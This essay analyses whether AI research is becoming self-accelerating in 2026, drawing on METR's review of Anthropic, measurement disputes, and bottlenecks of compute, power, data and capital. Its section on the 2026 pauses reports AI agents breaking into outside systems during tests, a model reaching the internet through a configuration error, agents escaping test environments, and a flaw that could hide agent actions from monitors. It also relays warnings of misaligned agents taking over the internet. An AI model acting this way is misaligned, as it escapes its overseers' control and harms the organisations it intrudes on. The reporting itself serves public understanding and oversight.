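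Even these figures may overstate how much AI research speeds itself up. Research also needs chips, so doubling the staff's productivity would less than double total research output.

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop must become about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The low end of METR's survey gives a figure within that range, although Naam's estimate sounds far more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent against 15. Much of the difference could therefore depend on how far we trust engineers' reports of their own productivity. Naam is wary of impressive scores because, according to OpenAI's records, its models reach 80 percent success without help only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. He expects AI to improve itself with increasing autonomy, but with diminishing returns unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

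The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also doubtful. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they use an economic model of the loop to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because ideas also get harder to find when r is 1.4. We also can't learn much about the loop from a rising cost per ECI point, because without better algorithms each additional point takes about 17 percent more training compute, however strong the loop is.

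Cunningham and colleagues' result may also be too low. They cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent a point, so 9 percent would be enough. But inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

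An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first twelve points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 percent a point, but each of the last four points would have added 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

Forethought's even odds and Cunningham and colleagues' negative verdict are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. As AI takes over more of the research, doubling software efficiency adds more to total research effort, and at full automation it could double that effort. With a return to research of 1, the loop would then be exactly at the threshold if experiments kept pace. So on their own figures, the loop could either speed itself up or fade under full automation.

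Crossing the threshold might also produce only a spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would fall by no more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains to be largest where AI can easily check its own results, as in making existing code run faster. AI research could therefore accelerate for a while without AI getting much better at most other work. Ord points out that a loop strength above or below 1 over some period is evidence about an explosion but cannot confirm one or rule it out.

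### Loops through chips and factories

If software improvements cannot sustain the acceleration, better chips or more of them might. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops and roughly estimates how likely each is to accelerate on its own once AI has fully automated it, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
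| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

AI research is more likely to speed itself up as the delays lengthen. Historically, each doubling of research on computing hardware has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, even though research effort had to keep rising to sustain Moore's law. The figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled, since hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment, but it would have to fall a long way to reach 1.

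In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so growth is at least exponential until materials run short, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster. Forethought estimates about a 75 percent chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and a 90 percent chance when chip production is included.

These odds are rough judgements, and they apply only after AI has automated the work. For chip production, that means mining, transport and construction as well as design. AI will probably automate software research first, because it involves no physical work and AI companies can collect the training data from their own staff. If the software feedback loop is weak, an explosion might therefore be delayed until robots are good enough to do the physical work. In that case, AI progress could start at about its 2020 to 2024 pace.

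A weaker version of these loops already exists through money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a loop can add to the research loop, so the two could be strong enough together even if neither is on its own.

### Can Kelly's argument dismiss this threshold?

Kelly's mirage moves because it depends on where the chart ends, whereas the strength of the feedback loop doesn't depend on any chart. The loop's strength is also the same whether we measure AI ability in ECI points or on a stretched version of that scale, because the stretching cancels out when we multiply the effects around the loop. If Franklin had drawn a chart in 1800, it could have shown a steeply rising curve, but no machine of his time did any research, so the loop's strength was zero and not near the threshold.

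Kelly has a stronger case against the infinite slope, because delays in the loop rule it out unless they can shrink to nothing. He may also be right that the crossing would feel ordinary. With r at 1.05, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last, and with r at 0.95, about 4 percent more. After five doublings, the doubling time has fallen by 15 percent at the higher r and risen by 20 percent at the lower, a difference that rough data could hide. There is still a threshold at r = 1, but the change is smooth because r passes through it gradually. Kelly inferred from this kind of smoothness that there is no threshold.

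Kelly's doubt about whether human minds could start the loop is more relevant than his charts. People have built systems that contribute to AI research, so the loop has started in a weak form. Whether it can sustain itself depends on how quickly the research gets harder. If r turns out to be 0.7, Kelly will have been right to expect no explosion from software alone, although he could not have learned this from a historical chart.

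## Do the measurements of 2026 show something new?

None of the earlier alarms included a measurement of the feedback loop it predicted. The present would be different if AI progress had sped up, AI's own work had caused the speedup, and someone outside the companies had checked both. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that progress had sped up at one company, and a plausible case that AI had caused most of the speedup. The outside check is the weakest of the three, because the public cannot see most of what the checkers saw.

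### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

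Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They had not expected this speedup, because new ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress had come from using more computing power. But they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of it.

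METR also looked for limits in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments that might stop progress within the next twelve months. The team saw no sign of a serious limit, but they have little confidence in this view, which changed several times as they learned more. They did not measure whether the loop can sustain itself, and a loop too weak to do so could still double the pace of progress once.

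### From test scores to a speed

Outsiders can follow one part of the case in some detail. It uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit all the scores together, on the assumption that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If k is 1, two more units of ability raise the score to 88 percent, the next two to 98 percent, and the next two to 99.8 percent. Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, then, a large gain in ability barely changes the score, and a few faulty questions can hide it. Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to this point. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company itself had become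 less sure of its own estimate in August because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

METR found that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale. The scale matters a good deal. Suppose a company's best model solves 50 tasks out of 100, then 60 a year later, then 75 the year after. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, progress sped up by half. But if the tasks between the sixtieth and the seventy-fifth are closer together in difficulty, an equal gain in ability lets the model solve more of them, and progress may not have sped up at all.

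When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that nearly all of METR's variations still gave a figure around two. So 1.1 looks like an outlier, though the scores alone don't rule it out.

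The index may also miss progress. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not begun to rise much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR mentions this kind of gap as one reason its estimate could be too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the index includes only tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI may have improved less at other work.

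### A jump or a faster climb?

METR compares the pace before October 2025 with the pace since, and the result of such a comparison depends on where the break falls. For example, a score might rise by 12 points a year, jump once by 8 points because the company has trained an unusually large model, and then go on rising by 12 points a year. An analyst who puts the break just before the jump will find that the average pace since then is faster than the old one.

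| Time since the break | Points gained | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 | 2.3 times |
| 1 year | 20 | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 32 | 1.3 times |
| 4 years | 56 | 1.2 times |

The underlying pace never changed. If the analyst places the break just after the jump instead, the same history shows a slowdown, from an average of 16 points a year in the two years before the break to 12 points a year after it.

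The philosopher Toby Ord objects to METR's figure on these grounds. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than the models before it, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Allowing for that, Rodriguez reports, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's own figures make this plausible. The company's trend line through Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above the line. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would add about 26 points in a year. Without those 5.8 points it would add 20, or roughly 1.5 times the old rate. (This is a rough sum, since METR fitted its own baseline.)

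Others had suggested before METR's study that the jump might be a one-off. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company that makes such a leap brings future progress forward and cannot keep making leaps at the same rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also treats the jump as possibly temporary. Later models may fall back to a slower pace, though it might still be faster than the old one. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only one point above the old line. That fits a one-off jump, but it is weak evidence because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model.

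Later models provide a better test of whether Mythos was a lone jump. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three more, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and all were still unreleased at the time of the study. If Mythos had been a lone jump, adding later models should have lowered the estimated acceleration, as in the table. Instead, METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times given in the technical document that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the new models account for its higher figure. This counts against Ord's reading, unless the new models also came from exceptionally large training runs.

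METR's finding about compute doesn't quite settle that. Training compute could have kept growing at the same average rate while Anthropic concentrated it in fewer, larger models, which would make scores rise in bigger steps. The public did not see the compute figures that METR saw, so outsiders cannot tell how well METR could rule this out.

Anyone who searches a noisy straight line for its sharpest bend will find one, and the pace after it will look faster than the pace before, so it helps to have another reason for choosing the date of the break. Here, the reason is that by October 2025 Claude could write code on its own for hours at a time. But METR lists several reasons to think that the baseline, Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, was abnormally slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

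### Why the public trend looks steadier

Epoch AI's public index shows much less of a change. In data up to 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at released models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

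Unreleased models could explain the difference. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, whereas the public series dates models by their release. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 24 points a year, and over one year the delay before release grows from one month to five. The public then sees only eight months of progress in that year, or 16 points, and the trend looks normal. The delay cannot grow for ever, and once it stops growing, the public series should bend upwards if the internal acceleration is real.

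Anthropic may also have sped up while the frontier did not. For example, if the best score in the industry rises by 15 points a year, a company that starts level with the frontier and gains 10 points a year will be 10 points behind after two years. If it then gains 25 points in the third year, it catches up, even though the frontier's pace has not changed.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate does drop, to 1.4 times, when it includes models from other developers. The team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so that part of the later rise is the scores catching up, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced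 by it.

The two indexes also use different tests. Anthropic may optimise its models more for the benchmarks it runs itself, which would raise its internal scores relative to Epoch's independent ones. When Mythos Preview appeared, Ramez Naam tried to correct for this by using a Claude Opus model to convert between the two scales. This works only if the tuning affects Opus and Mythos Preview equally, and it may not.

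### Task lengths, and a measure that ran out

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models complete half the time, might have settled the question, but METR ran out of tasks too early. In January 2026 it replaced flawed tasks with longer ones and published new doubling times, which depend heavily on when the fit begins. Task length doubled about every 196 days in the fit starting in 2019, every 131 days in the fit from 2023, and every 89 days in the fit from 2024. In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

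This speed-up began well before AI could do much AI research, so it probably had another cause. *METR Time Horizons* points to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Companies were devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to it. That share cannot keep multiplying once it is large, so the paper predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A real acceleration can therefore come from an easy new source of improvement that soon runs out.

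Since then the series has become much less useful for recent models. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The suite behind the original graph had few long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in it, of which 66 take a person between one and thirty seconds. The largest group, with 97 tasks, includes some that take less than eight hours and some that take up to thirty hours. The remaining seven are research tasks, which all take at least eight hours. So the series cannot show whether the change that METR dates to October 2025 continued through the summer of 2026.

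### How much of it is AI's doing?

The 80 percent figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the whole pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. Without that contribution, progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI's extra help multiplies the pace by about 1.6. The same calculation gives the following results for the ends of METR's range.

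| Pace compared with 2024–2025 | Pace without AI's extra help | Effect of that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

METR calls the 80 percent a guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR believes that causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025 and that AI has since become the main cause. Its public evidence is partly the timing and partly what people told it. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI's help they now try far more.

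The finding is more striking because compute growth has been steady. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and that contribution has not changed, progress from everything else must now be 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9 times the earlier rate. More staff could explain some of that increase. It is hard to think of anything besides AI that could have caused most of it for a whole year, but the headcount figures that would test this are not public.

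Employees' estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these polls very little weight. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, work as a whole could still be only 1.6 times as fast. Suppose AI does four weeks of a ten-week project twelve times as fast, but the other six weeks, spent waiting for training runs or deciding what to try, stay the same. The project then takes a little over six weeks, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

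Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic models the eightfold rise means each researcher's output more than doubled, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption is doubtful, because code that takes almost no effort to write is more likely to include lines that nobody needed.

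When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter test. It asked whether the company would be just as happy if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. It considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

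A wider survey gives reason for the same caution. Technical workers reported to METR (2026) that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and, in the median answer, three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish measures of how much research AI does. Anthropic's index put Claude's share of the work at 26 percent in August, though the company noted that its own models had made the underlying ratings. Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolated the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

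However, a rise in Claude's share of the work doesn't necessarily mean that research is going faster. Suppose researchers do 1,000 tasks and Claude adds 350 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. If the index simply counted tasks, Claude would be leading 26 percent of them, even though the researchers had handed over none of their own. Those experiments might be valuable, or most might lead nowhere. The index does show that Claude can do much more of the work than it could six months earlier, which we would expect to see before a larger change of pace.

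OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives later and more informative figures. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work that takes four to eight hours. Success also varied by the kind of work: 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

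In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which avoids asking how productive they feel. The median answer was 40 percent. In a separate question about computing power, it was 30 percent. If a team with 60 percent of its people and the agents is worth as much as a full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The same reasoning gives about 1.4 for computing power. These numbers, which come from a different company, are still opinions, but they are close to the effect implied by METR's guess and far below 12.

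### A check with most of the evidence missing

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made cuts and where they mattered. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

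Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but this gives a company more reason to hide evidence of a self-improving loop as that evidence gets stronger.

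METR is independent in most important respects. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

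METR had also criticised the company before. Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. Six months later METR found what looked very much like such an acceleration.

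The next risk report, in August, shows what an outsider with access can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was true but left most readers with the wrong impression, because the central estimate in the private version was, according to Brinsa, just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

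The factor of two matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In September, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, but did not claim a doubling.

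Rodriguez reports that the company has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the line, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company had a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, since it was about to sell shares, but it also had a reason to delay the admission, because crossing the line brings obligations. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, but none seems to have appeared by the end of the month.

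OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. In November, Zvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had also published how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time, and had called on others to do the same. Such figures would help most if every company calculated them the same way, since outsiders could then distinguish a general acceleration from one company catching up.

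### Who changed their minds

The study changed the views of several people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and he considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than he did before. His colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had passed its threshold.

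Shlegeris has replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact. This is a fair reply for anyone who trusts METR's judgement, but it shifts the argument from published scores to redacted reasoning that other readers cannot examine. Most of the people who revised their views had read the same redacted report as the public, so their agreement adds little independent support.

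The forecasts of superintelligence also require more than a doubled pace. At a steady twice the old rate, ten years of expected progress would take five. For it to take one or two, the acceleration itself has to grow. Rodriguez describes a course in which two years of progress take first one year, then six months, then three months. METR saw some signs that growth rates had recently risen further, and it could not exclude a much faster pace within six months. But the published comparison covers only two periods, before and after, and METR would need at least one more, measured in the same way, to show that the acceleration is growing. Naam's September estimate that the loop must become several times stronger before it can sustain itself is therefore still compatible with everything METR has published.

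Many readers compared the result with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. A speed-up like the one METR found does not come until early 2027 in the scenario, so both Rodriguez and Zvi put the world a few months ahead of it. But the scenario's multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which it treats as about half of all progress, while METR's applies to the total. If compute keeps growing as before, total progress doubles when algorithmic progress triples. At Ord's figure of 1.4 for the total, algorithmic progress would be only 1.8 times as fast as before, and much of the supposed lead over the scenario would disappear.

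## What could knock an intelligence explosion off its path?

Forethought's estimate of the chance that AI research would accelerate itself leaves out regulation and war, so its researchers say the overall chance is lower. Shortages, accidents and nervous investors could also get in the way. Most of these would delay an intelligence explosion or change its rate. Short of a lasting worldwide ban or a catastrophe, it is hard to think of an outside shock that would end one. An explosion could also fade without any shock, as population growth did, if the next improvement became too hard to find.

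### Chips and electricity

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At about two kilowatts each, including cooling, the processors would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as roughly 165,000 American homes. If the power behind the leading run doubled every year, it would reach about 6 gigawatts in 2031 and 200 gigawatts in 2036, more than two fifths of current average US electricity use. Utilities could hardly add capacity that fast, so growth in the power used for training would have to slow within a decade.

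A company that can't get more chips or power can still run better software on the chips it has. If growth in computing power accounts for about half of AI progress, stopping that growth would at first halve the pace. The remaining progress might then slow too, because better algorithms come partly from bigger experiments.

How much a shortage of new chips would slow an intelligence explosion depends on the strength of the software feedback loop. If better software can sustain the acceleration by itself, the shortage would hardly interrupt it; otherwise, further acceleration has to wait for chips. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain and is followed by a slower one driven by better chips and more factories. Physical limits would not stop that second stage early. Forethought guesses that chips could become about 100 times better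 with the present kind of technology, and that energy collected on Earth would allow about 100,000 times as much chip production. The nearer obstacle is that factories and power stations take years to build.

### Computing power for experiments

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AI companies spend most of their research computing power on experiments and on producing data, not on final training runs. That computing power would become much scarcer once AI did the research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith on Noahpinion, expects an automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person. If a thousand of them replaced a thousand people on the same chips, each piece of work would get about a fiftieth of the computing power it gets now.

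Progress would speed up far less than fiftyfold unless extra thinking could replace most of the missing experiments. METR did not expect a serious bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that view.

Safety measures use the same chips as the AI work itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. If a company had to monitor everything it ran at that rate, five sixths of its computing power would be left for the work itself. For a company whose computing power triples every year, this would be a one-time delay of about two months.

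### Training data

For mathematics and code, a model can write thousands of practice problems and a computer can throw out those whose answers fail a check. Other kinds of work need human experts. Companies buy or build reinforcement-learning environments, which are a little like video games in which a model practises a job, and spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments, told Transformer that his work on defending models against malicious instructions depends on a limited supply of specialists, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

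Anthropic had a version of this problem by the spring of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that people had to judge every one the automated checks flagged. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month in April and found faults in more than 10 percent of them.

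Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, expects the need for data to prolong an intelligence explosion by several years. Much of what researchers and chip engineers know isn't written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Forethought's Tom Davidson is more optimistic, partly because humans show that much more efficient learning is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

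The teenager's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long it would take to find a method for it, and Reed suspects that automated researchers will be worst at finding new ideas of this kind. Still, a lack of data seems more likely to limit how far an explosion spreads than to prevent it from starting, because much of AI research produces results that a computer can check. A company might have superhuman AI researchers for some years before it had an AI that could run a factory.

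### Capital

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even that much money runs out quickly when costs grow exponentially. If a company spends $30 billion on computing power this year and doubles the amount every year, $81 billion would cover this year and most of the next, and the year after that would cost $120 billion.

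An AI company with growing costs must either increase its revenue as fast as those costs or keep raising money from investors. If investors lost confidence, spending could grow only as fast as revenue allowed. That would change the rate of progress, possibly for years, but existing chips would keep running, and the surviving companies could buy the others' chips cheaply. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), but this is very weak evidence of whether investors will pay for the next round of growth.

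### War and trade barriers

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most of the supply at once, and replacement factories would take years to build. After two years without new chips, a company that had expected to triple its computing power every year would have a ninth of what it had planned. Deliveries would then resume at about their old level or below it, so the company would remain two years or more behind its plan.

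A blockade would do much less to a software explosion already running on chips in American data centres. Forethought thinks an explosion that needed better chips would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A war or an export ban in any of those places could interrupt it.

Export controls are a deliberate version of this shock, aimed at one country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such controls slow China's AI companies, and they affect the leading companies mainly by changing how much time those companies can lose before somebody overtakes them.

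### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already halted part of their training because of accidents. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. The table includes both companies' pauses and some that had other causes.

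| Company | When (2026) | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April, about a month | Changes to training environments | Faulty environments returned once fixed |
| OpenAI | From 20 July | The service that ran code during training | Work resumed piece by piece under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs came back first, the largest on 28 August |
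| Anthropic | August, several weeks | Higher-risk training environments | Most were running again by 31 August |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Both resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Planned for January at the earliest |

OpenAI shut down its code-running service on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI said its summer pause "did not halt all research". Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the restart.

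The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports.

OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so halting a release may not slow the feedback loop unless the company needs the revenue.

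These accidents did little damage, and the pauses lasted weeks. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. More accidents are possible. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

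After a serious AI disaster, governments might halt development for years. Nuclear power is a rough precedent. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But orders had collapsed before the accident because reactors cost too much and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and other countries kept building them. An AI disaster would probably have to frighten several governments at once to have a similar effect, and commercial demand for AI would be much stronger than it was for reactors.

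### Did progress slow down?

No public measure shows a clear slowdown in progress from the pauses. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, six days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and raised the best score on Epoch's index roughly in line with the earlier trend. METR studied Anthropic until late October and found that the company's progress had sped up, even though the period covered included the April freeze and the August pause.

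We can learn very little from this because the expected effect is so small. OpenAI's two training pauses total about 25 days. At Epoch's recent trend of 14 points a year, OpenAI would have lost about one point even if all its progress had stopped on those days and it had never made up the time. Individual models deviate from the trend by more than that, as Claude Mythos Preview did. Progress would have to stop completely for about eleven weeks to cause a loss of three points, which might just be visible.

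The measures also lag behind events. OpenAI had presumably done much of Astra's training before the summer pause, so any effect of the pause would show up mainly in later models. Nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the pauses. The staff who could not run experiments had other work to do, some of which may have made later research faster. We would need perhaps a year of scores from models trained after the pauses to tell a lasting delay from a return to the old trend.

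The companies say the disruption was expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and took some researchers off training. The pauses show that a company can stop part of its work and start again within weeks when nothing it needs has been destroyed. They don't show what would happen after a shock that destroyed factories or lasted for years.

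### How much time does a slowdown buy?

A pause in AI development can delay an AI system by less than the length of the pause, because the company keeps adding chips while it waits. Suppose a company's chips can do one unit of work this year, two next year and four the year after, and it needs three units to build an AI system that can take over its research. Without a pause, it finishes in two years.

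| Policy | Work in each year | Finished after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1, 2 | 2 years | – |
| One-year pause, chips keep arriving | 0, 2, 1 | 2 years 3 months | 3 months |
| One-year pause, no new chips during it | 0, 1, 2 | 3 years | 1 year |
| The company may use only half its chips | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2 years 9 months | 9 months |
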